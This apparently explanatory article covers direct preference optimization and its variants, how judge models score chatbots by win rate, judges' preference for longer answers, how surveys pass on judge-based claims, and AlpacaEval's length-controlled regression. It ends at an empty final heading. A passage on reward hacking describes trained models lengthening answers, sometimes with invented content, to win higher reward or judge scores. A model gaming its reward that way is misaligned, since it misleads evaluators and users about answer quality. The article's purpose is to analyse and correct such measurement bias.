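# Judge-model win rates and length bias as evidence in surveys of preference optimization

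## How preference-trained models are compared by a judge model

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better, so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Developers usually apply it late in building a chat model, after training the model on a large body of text and then on example answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023 and has many variants. Researchers who survey the field compare these methods and often name a best one.

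Much of the evidence for rankings of preference-training methods is a win rate, which is how often a second language model, acting as judge, picks the trained model's answer over a fixed model's answer. Judge models tend to pick longer answers, and preference training tends to lengthen answers. A method can therefore rank higher partly because its answers are longer, and the more length contributes, the less useful the ranking is.

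### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, $x$, and two answers to it: the preferred answer $y_w$ (for "win") and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ (for "lose"). To learn from such pairs, a training method needs an assumption about how choices reflect quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

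$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is 50 per cent when they are equal, 73 per cent for a lead of one point and 88 per cent for a lead of two.

The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then let this model write two answers to each prompt, collect people's choices between them, and fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts $r$, so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities match the choices. In the third step they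 use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, less a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model), $D_{KL}$ measures how far the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

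Rafailov and colleagues got rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with some algebra. The best possible model under the objective above has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, in which the language model itself does the work of the reward model:

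$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs in the dataset. The log-ratio $h(y)$ compares the probability the model now gives an answer with the probability the reference model gives it. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in the brackets is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

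The variants that recur in surveys each change something in this recipe:

- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, in order to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), the subject of *KTO* (2024), needs no pairs and learns from a yes-or-no label on each single answer.
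- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops the reference model and adds a term for the odds of the preferred answer over the other to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that *ORPO* (2024) needs one training stage where DPO needs two.
- CPO, which comes from work on machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), also drops the reference model and adds a supervised term on the preferred answer.
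- R-DPO, from Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, adds a length term, $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$, inside the DPO loss, so that pairs with a longer preferred answer count for less.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin.

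### How a judge model produces a win rate

After training a model with one of these losses, a researcher still has to check whether its answers improved. Many prompts, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression" from the AlpacaEval test set, have no answer key. Researchers therefore commonly ask a judge model to compare the trained model's answer with a baseline answer that a fixed model wrote to the same prompt. AlpacaEval 2 is a widely used benchmark of this kind.

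1. The tested model answers an instruction. The baseline answer to the same instruction is already on file.
2. A program places the instruction and the two answers in a prompt for the judge model, in random order.
3. The judge model indicates which answer is better. The program reads off the probability behind that choice, so a close call counts as 0.55, say, and not as a full win.
4. The program averages these probabilities over all instructions and multiplies by 100.

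The random order in the second step matters because judge models tend to favour one position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0 per cent of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8 per cent, because it mostly chose whichever answer came first. Randomizing the order does not correct individual verdicts, but the errors roughly cancel over hundreds of prompts.

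Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the resulting win rate as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline model, $x$ an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ the two models' answers to it, and $f$ the judge's probability that $z_m$ is the better one. Take three invented prompts. On a request for bakery names the judge gives the tested model a probability of 0.80, on an explanation of the tides 0.55, and on a conversion of miles to kilometres 0.30. The average is 0.55, so the win rate is 55 per cent. A plain count of wins would have given two out of three, or 67 per cent. If the two models trade places the figure becomes 45 per cent, and a model compared with its own answers gets exactly 50.

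A win rate is meaningful only relative to its baseline and judge. GPT-4's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 95.3 per cent in the first version, which used OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and 23.6 per cent in the second, which used a stronger baseline and a new judge. On such a leaderboard, models trained with DPO and SimPO are each compared with the baseline, and the difference between their win rates stands in for a direct comparison.

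### The benchmarks

Four evaluations turn up again and again in this literature. Three use a judge model, and the fourth relies on people.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, as both the baseline and the judge. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled the instructions for *AlpacaFarm*, merging five public test sets so that the mix resembled what visitors had typed into an online demo of the Alpaca chatbot. Most are short, everyday requests. Besides the raw win rate, the benchmark now gives a length-controlled (LC) win rate, a regression estimate of what the raw win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

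Arena-Hard was designed to test models on harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena into some 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then rated each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The 500 prompts they kept are mostly technical problems. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It compares each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.

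MT-Bench works without a baseline. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics, each with a follow-up question, and the judge marks each answer out of ten. The result is an average mark, not a win rate, although surveys often print the two side by side. MT-Bench is also poor at separating models of similar quality. In a test of 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard separated 87.4 per cent of pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 83.2 per cent for the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6 per cent for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard is their own benchmark, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one with MT-Bench.

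Chatbot Arena compares models using human votes instead of a judge model. A visitor to the website types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) converts the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies DPO, but assigns a score to each model rather than a reward to each answer. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, under its later name LMArena, over 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Designers of judge-scored benchmarks aim to match its ranking.

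| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Who judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mark from 1 to 10 |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | None; two models at a time | Visitors | Bradley-Terry ranking |

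Accuracy-scored benchmarks need no judge, so a judge's taste cannot affect their scores. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and a program compares the model's final number with the right one. In IFEval, a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, for example on format or word count. MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. The coverage of such benchmarks is limited, since most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

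The two kinds of test can give very different results, and Zheng and colleagues reported an early example. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations. It scored higher than Alpaca-13B, a model nearly twice as large, on MT-Bench (5.95 against 4.53) but lower on MMLU (37.3 against 48.1). They inferred that training on a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly but adds little to its knowledge. They recommended using both kinds of benchmark together.

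### Why judge models replaced human raters

Researchers turned to judge models because human ratings cost more and take longer. When Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in 2023, they paid crowd workers 242 dollars to rate a single model on the 805 instructions. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 comparisons cost 300 dollars and take about ten hours with human raters, compared with 13.60 dollars and 24 minutes with the GPT-4 judge of its first version. A complete run of AlpacaEval 2 costs less than 10 dollars and takes less than three minutes. These differences affect which studies are feasible. Meng and colleagues compared ten training recipes, including plain SFT, on four starting models. At 242 dollars for each of the forty resulting models, human ratings on one benchmark would have cost nearly 10,000 dollars, not counting the trial runs used to choose each method's settings.

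Besides being cheap, judge models had to show some sign of agreeing with people. The evidence that they did dates from 2023 and concerns that year's models. Zheng and colleagues had 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models on MT-Bench, and collected about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater in 85 per cent of cases, while two human raters agreed with each other in 81 per cent. Including ties, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random verdicts. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that a pool of simulated judges agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for one further human.

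These results established judge models as a standard tool, and *FairJudge* (2026) still calls the approach a practical paradigm for evaluation. However, the headline figure is too high for comparisons between preference methods. The six models in the 2023 test ranged from the raw LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, which are easy for a judge to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people fell from nearly 100 per cent for very unequal models to about 70 per cent for closely matched ones. Two variants of DPO, trained from the same starting model on the same pairs, are likely to be closely matched. The figures are also lower on harder material. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a later test of judge models, the Arena-Hard judge running on GPT-4o scored 56.57 per cent overall.

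### Judge length bias and length growth

In this literature, "length bias" refers to two different things. The first is judge length bias, a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers beyond what their content warrants. The second is length growth, the increase in the length of a model's answers through preference training. Either can occur without the other, and they require different remedies.

Length bias in a judge model is hard to measure because a longer answer is sometimes better. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the GPT-4 judge chose the longer one with probability 0.68, and crowd workers did so with probability 0.64. The judge's preference therefore partly matches that of people, who may have had good reasons for it or may share the bias. To isolate the bias better, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a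 numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version as better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. GPT-4 was thus mostly unaffected by this repetition, but few trained models pad their answers so crudely, and the test shows little about padding that reads like detail.

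Park and colleagues measured length growth in DPO on two datasets of human preferences. In the first, a collection of dialogues from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7, a difference of about 5 per cent. In the second, summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained with standard DPO nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range of lengths in the data. The growth was larger when $\beta$ was small, which let the model move further from its reference. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the effect to the DPO loss itself, which it argues is sensitive to length despite having no length term. A modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent.

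The growth is not peculiar to DPO. In AlpacaFarm the average answer had 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning and 637 after PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. (The paper prints "tokens" for the second figure, but Dubois and colleagues capped these answers at 300 tokens, so characters must be meant.)

Suppose preference training makes a model's answers longer but no better in content. A judge that favors the longer of two answers will give the trained model a higher probability of winning on many prompts, so the win rate, the average of those probabilities, will rise.

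## How much of the evidence in published surveys comes from judge models

Length-inflated win rates matter more to a survey the more it relies on win rates. That reliance is hard to determine from the surveys themselves, because they often repeat a paper's result without naming the test that produced it. Research on preference optimization has used judge models for evidence since the first DPO paper.

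### GPT-4 as judge in the first DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023 and used a judge model for two of them. The exception was the first task, in which a language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They plotted each method's reward against how far its model had drifted from the reference model, and DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every distance.

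The second task was to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones in about 61 per cent of cases and PPO's in about 57 per cent, with each method at its best setting for randomness in the output. The third task was to reply to a person in a dialogue. The researchers could not get a PPO-trained model to perform better than the base model, so as a stand-in for PPO they generated 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. GPT-4 rated DPO about as good as this compute-heavy procedure or slightly better.

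Rafailov and colleagues then checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human raters. Both compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, and GPT-4 did so with two different prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that better covered the important information in the post. It chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that also made conciseness a criterion. Changing the prompt moved DPO's win rate against PPO from 47 per cent, a narrow loss, to 54 per cent, a narrow win. Among the human raters it was 58 per cent.

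Rafailov and colleagues sensibly used the concise prompt for their main results, because its win rates were closer to the human ones. On summaries, the human verdicts favour DPO more strongly than GPT-4's do. GPT-4 also agreed with individual raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other (67 to 70 per cent, compared with 65). But they compared GPT-4 with human raters only on summaries, not on dialogues, and with 272 human verdicts on DPO. Even with the concise prompt, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning had a win rate against PPO of 32 per cent when GPT-4 judged, compared with 43 per cent when people did.

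Judge length bias was thus on record in the paper that introduced DPO, and in that case it worked against DPO.

### How a claim changes on its way into a survey

The abstract of the DPO paper says that DPO controls sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and "matches or improves response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue". *Large Language Models* (2024), a general survey from February 2024, reduces this to one sentence and drops "matches or", stating that DPO exceeds RLHF's ability to control sentiment and improves response quality in summarization.

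The survey drops several qualifications. It changes "matches or improves" to "improves", and it turns the comparison with PPO into a comparison with RLHF in general, although PPO is only one way to do the reinforcement learning. It omits the dialogue task, which had no working PPO model to compare with, and the fact that a classifier measured the sentiment while GPT-4 judged the summaries. Each omission is small, and a survey that covers the whole field in one volume has to shorten, but together they turn a lead of about four points in one judge's win rates into a general fact about quality.

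*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (July 2025) first repeats the original cautious claim that DPO "can match or exceed" PPO-based RLHF. It then gives average rewards of 0.72 for DPO and 0.53 for PPO on the film reviews, and −0.20 and −0.26 respectively on the Reddit summaries. A few lines later, it describes a performance gap in DPO's favour, which it explains by saying that PPO has to estimate values from noisy samples while DPO solves the problem analytically.

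These numbers are a weak basis for that explanation. In the DPO paper, the main result on summaries was a GPT-4 win rate, and the result on film reviews was a curve of reward against drift. A single reward figure doesn't show how far the model drifted to reach it. Rewards also have no common unit, so 0.72 on one task can't be compared with −0.20 on another, and the survey doesn't name the reward model behind either figure. If the summary rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.06 corresponds to a preference probability of $\sigma(0.06)$, or 51.5 per cent, which is close to chance.

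The same passage gives a win rate of 53 per cent on summaries for a model trained on AI feedback over one trained on human feedback. It does not specify whether people or a judge model compared the summaries, and "win rate" can mean either.

### A count over five surveys

A small count across five surveys gives an idea of how often surveys identify their evidence. Two are the broad surveys above. The third, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), covers reinforcement learning at every stage of a model's development. The other two specialize in preference optimization. They are *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, by Winata, Zhao and colleagues, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications*, a survey of DPO by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) whose revised version cites work up to 2026.

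We count comparative claims, meaning statements that one preference-training method gives better, equal or worse results than another. Claims about memory, speed or the kind of data a method needs do not count. The evidence for a claim is whatever the survey names beside it: a judge model, human raters, a reward model, or a test with right answers. For the two specialized surveys, the count covers the main text on language models. For the three broad ones, it covers only the passage that compares DPO, or a variant of DPO, with another method, so "not mentioned" in the table applies only to that passage.

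| Survey | Comparative scores | Evidence named beside the claims | Judge named, and type of win rate | Length as a fault of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models* | None, prose only | None | No | Not mentioned |
| Winata and colleagues | None, prose only | Mostly none; a synthetic experiment for IPO, code generation for DPO | GPT-4 Turbo, raw and LC, but in a separate chapter | The trained model and the judge |
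| *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* | Two pairs of rewards and one win rate | Reward; no rater given for the win rate | No | Not mentioned |
| *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* | None, prose only | None | No | Not mentioned |
| Xiao and colleagues | One difference in accuracy | Accuracy for a few claims, none for most | No | The trained model |

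Some of the evidence in the surveys comes from judge models, as the entries on individual methods in Winata and colleagues show. A literal count would find none, because no comparative claim in the counted text names a judge model as its evidence. The counted text also contains no case of a survey's own authors rerunning the methods.

Their chapter on offline methods, which train on a fixed set of pairs, has eleven entries on variants of DPO for language models. Six of the entries claim better results than DPO or other variants:

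- IPO avoids DPO's overfitting, in a synthetic experiment.
- f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance, may give a better trade-off between diversity and accuracy, in small tests on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues.
- RSO, which uses a reward model to select training answers closer to those of the ideal model, improves DPO's performance.
- R-DPO improves the quality of the model by reducing verbosity.
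- SimPO "is claimed to match or even outperform" DPO.
- RainbowPO, which combines parts of several variants, gives the best performance when training Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions.

The survey names no test for the last four claims, but the original papers do for three of them. Meng and colleagues based the case for SimPO mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, Park and colleagues evaluated R-DPO with GPT-4 as judge, and the main results for RainbowPO are win rates on AlpacaEval 2. At least half of the six claims therefore rest partly or mainly on judge models, and readers can't tell this from the survey. The omission is especially unfortunate for RainbowPO, because the people who wrote the survey also developed that method.

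Two of the surveys describe the benefits of β-DPO without naming a test that showed them. This variant of DPO changes $\beta$ from one batch of training pairs to the next, depending on how good the pairs appear to be, and filters out some of them. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* reports that it improved DPO's "robustness and alignment performance" under varied data conditions. Xiao and colleagues credit it with preventing overfitting to noisy data. The first survey keeps its treatment of alignment methods short on the grounds that comprehensive surveys of them already exist. This is reasonable for a book-length subject, but readers can find the missing detail in those earlier surveys only if they include it.

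Five surveys are far too few to support a percentage for the field, and a different five might give a different result. Some surveys do print judge scores. Liu and colleagues (2025) report them alongside results from tests with right answers, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) recommend a method largely because of them. The count supports only the narrower conclusion that a survey with no win rates may still pass on judge verdicts.

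### What the specialized surveys make of judges and length

Winata and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their closing discussion, where they write that the comparative performance of the methods "remains unclear", particularly where the comparisons were not fair. They note that results depend heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, that trying many settings takes a lot of compute, and that researchers who propose a new method may not tune the competing methods properly. They add that the judge may give higher scores to answers from its own model family, longer answers, or answers in a certain position. They call for a common benchmark of preference-tuning methods so that users can see what each one is good for.

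This advice is sound, but it appears far from the claims it affects. A reader who looks up R-DPO in the survey reads that it improves quality, but not that this verdict came from a judge known to favor longer answers. The evaluation chapter does name GPT-4 Turbo, but it contains two errors. Length-controlled AlpacaEval leaves the answers at their original lengths and adjusts for length with a regression, but the chapter presents it as a measurement on answers of similar length. The chapter also describes GPT-4 Turbo as the judge that replaced text-davinci-003, which was actually the baseline.

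Xiao and colleagues instead treat length under reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Their main example is answers growing longer, sometimes with invented content. They describe four remedies. R-DPO, SimPO and LD-DPO change the loss, and LD-DPO does so to separate the preference for length from other preferences. LIFT-DPO changes only the data, by adding length limits to the instructions and rejecting preferred answers that exceed them.

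All four remedies act on the model in training, and the survey does not consider that the evaluation may also reward length. A researcher who follows the survey may therefore choose SimPO to shorten answers and then measure its success with a raw win rate, which could easily fall because the answers are shorter, even if they are better.

The survey's list of evaluation benchmarks would not help either. It omits AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Of its four entries, Chatbot Arena relies on human votes, while RewardBench, RewardBench2 and VL-RewardBench test whether a model can recognize the best of several answers. In RewardBench2, for example, one answer in four is right, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. A DPO-trained model can take such a test because its probabilities imply a reward for any answer, as the derivation of the DPO loss shows, but the test measures how well the model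 recognizes good answers, which is a different skill from writing them.

The survey's only comparative figure also concerns recognition. On data unlike the training data, the reward implied by a DPO-trained model was on average 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a separately trained reward model, across five settings. The test marks each choice right or wrong, so a judge model's bias toward long answers does not affect it at the time of testing, but it also does not show which method produces the better chatbot.

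Xiao and colleagues make two claims about DPO and PPO that are difficult to reconcile. In their section on applications, they report that the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2, openly available model families from Meta and Alibaba, found DPO superior to algorithms like PPO at instruction following and safety. Elsewhere they write that standard DPO performs worse than online methods, which keep generating new answers during training and include PPO, and that it often generalizes less well. Both claims could be true of different models, data and tests, but a reader can't tell without knowing which tests were used.

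The test behind the Llama 3 claim is easy to find in Meta's 2024 report, which singles out instruction-following benchmarks "like IFEval", in which a program checks the answers. At least part of the claim therefore does not depend on a judge model. Leaving out the test can hide good evidence as well as doubtful evidence, so it would be a mistake to discount every unlabelled claim in a survey as a judge's verdict. Winata and colleagues cite a similar case, a study that found DPO failed to improve performance on difficult tasks such as code generation, where a program can usually check the result.

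Judge models also label training data. Xiao and colleagues list 13 preference datasets with human labels and 22 with labels from AI models, some of them for images as well as text. For UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 rows, GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. For Nectar, which has about 183,000 rows, it ranked seven answers to each prompt. A model trained on such data learns to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. If GPT-4 Turbo then judges the trained model's answers, a high win rate shows that they match the judge's preferences, but not that people would prefer them. Human labels in training would not settle that either, but they would not come from the same family of models as the judge.

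### Tests in newer method papers

Papers that introduce new methods still used AlpacaEval 2 prominently in 2025. The newer variants in Xiao and colleagues' survey include ε-DPO, which adjusts the KL penalty for each training pair, and α-DPO, which adjusts the margin by which the preferred answer has to lead. The original papers on both report AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard among their main results. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, and they provide no evidence about 2026.

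Reliance on judge models probably depends on the subject. Mathematical reasoning can be checked against right answers, so Xiao and colleagues describe the gains from Step-DPO, which trains on single steps of a solution instead of whole answers, as gains in accuracy. General chat cannot be checked this way. A survey that lists a chat method and a reasoning method together as improvements is therefore likely to be mixing two kinds of evidence, even if each original paper chose a suitable test.

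### What can be said for the surveys

Many surveys set out to do something other than rank methods, so it would be unfair to judge them only as rankings. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) breaks every method down into a model, data, feedback and an algorithm to show how methods relate and where their strengths might be combined. Xiao and colleagues organize their survey around research questions, such as what kind of feedback a method needs and whether it can do without a reference model. Winata and colleagues write DPO and ten variants in one notation, which makes it easy to see that R-DPO is DPO with a length term. These comparisons of how methods work would be useful even if every published win rate were wrong.

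When most of these variants appeared, there was no cheap alternative to a judge model for evaluating open-ended chat. Rerunning a dozen methods with properly tuned settings is a research project in itself, so it is hard to fault a survey for reporting the only evidence that exists.

The defence holds for surveys that map ideas and for relying on judge models, but it does not justify failing to mention the judge. When a survey states that one method outperforms another, readers need to know which test and judge were used and whether the win rate was raw or length-controlled. These details fit in half a line. The entry on SimPO needed only to add that the claim rested mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

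## How AlpacaEval corrects a win rate for length

Two models can switch ranks depending on whether their win rates are raw or length-controlled (LC). The judge model compares answers only at their actual lengths, so in 2024 Dubois and colleagues used a regression on its verdicts to estimate which answers it would have preferred at equal length.

### How much one sentence changes a raw win rate

AlpacaEval's developers at first chose not to correct for length. They had built the tool to help develop their own Alpaca chatbot, and in their data human raters had biases similar to the judge's. But with a public leaderboard, anyone could try to rank higher by making answers longer.

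Dubois and colleagues tested six models with the plain instructions, with "Answer with as much detail as possible" added, and with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own plain answers fell from 50 to 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3 per cent when it was asked to be detailed.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, LC | Plain, raw | Plain, LC | Detailed, raw | Detailed, LC |
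|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Some of the change in the raw figures may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include something useful that a concise one lacks. But GPT-4 Turbo's figures vary by 41 points across prompts, which is more than the 34 points between it and GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, under plain instructions. Claude 2.1 even beat GPT-4 Turbo when Claude was asked for detail and GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise. A ranking of models should not depend this much on a sentence in the prompt.

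### The regression

Dubois and colleagues assume that a model influences the judge in two ways. Good answers win more often directly, and long answers win more often through the judge's length bias. The regression predicts each verdict from three terms:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

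Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline answer $z_b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The model term measures how much stronger the tested model is than the baseline after accounting for the other two terms. It includes the effects of everything about the model that has no separate term in the regression, including its formatting and tone.

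The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference, then applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Tanh gives 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so each additional standard deviation adds much less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.

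The instruction term accounts for how some tasks suit the baseline model better than others. GPT-4 Turbo may be far ahead on coding, for instance, and only slightly ahead on recipes. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ values express how strongly each model's results depend on it. The choice of model does not affect the instructions, but accounting for their difficulty removes some noise from the other estimates.

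To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The three terms are chosen so that the result still behaves like a win rate. All three change sign when the two models are swapped, so the two LC win rates add up to 100%. All three are zero when a model is compared with itself, which gives a win rate of 50%.

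This example applies the correction to a single instruction and omits the instruction term. If the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1.0 and the tested answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $1.0 \times \tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the sum is 0.36. The regression then predicts that the judge will prefer the tested answer with a probability of $\sigma(0.36)$, or about 59 per cent. At equal length only the model term remains, and the probability falls to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 40 per cent, so the judge is now more likely to prefer the other answer.

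The same correction raises the score of a model with short answers. If the tested answer had been one standard deviation shorter, the raw prediction would have been 24 per cent and the corrected prediction would still have been 40 per cent. If it had been two standard deviations longer, the raw prediction would have been 64 per cent, only five points higher than for an answer one standard deviation longer.

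### Fitting the coefficients

The leaderboard had over 120 models, each with verdicts on 805 instructions. With 128 models, the regression would have 1,189 coefficients (three for each model and one for each instruction) and 103,040 verdicts to estimate them from. To avoid fitting noise, Dubois and colleagues still penalize large coefficients and use cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

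AlpacaEval fits the regression in two stages. The first stage estimates the difficulty of every instruction from all models together, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. The second keeps those difficulties and fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change published scores. Re-estimating the difficulties for each new model could make the second stage slightly more precise, but it would change all of those scores.

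Because the regression is fitted separately for each model, each length coefficient also comes only from that model's own answers. The fit compares the judge's verdicts on instructions where the model wrote much more than the baseline with those where it wrote about as much or less. If a model's answers were always longer by a similar amount, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate its effect from that of the model term. Part of the benefit of length would then remain in the LC win rate. Preference training that lengthens all of a model's answers could bring it closer to this case.

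### What the correction changed

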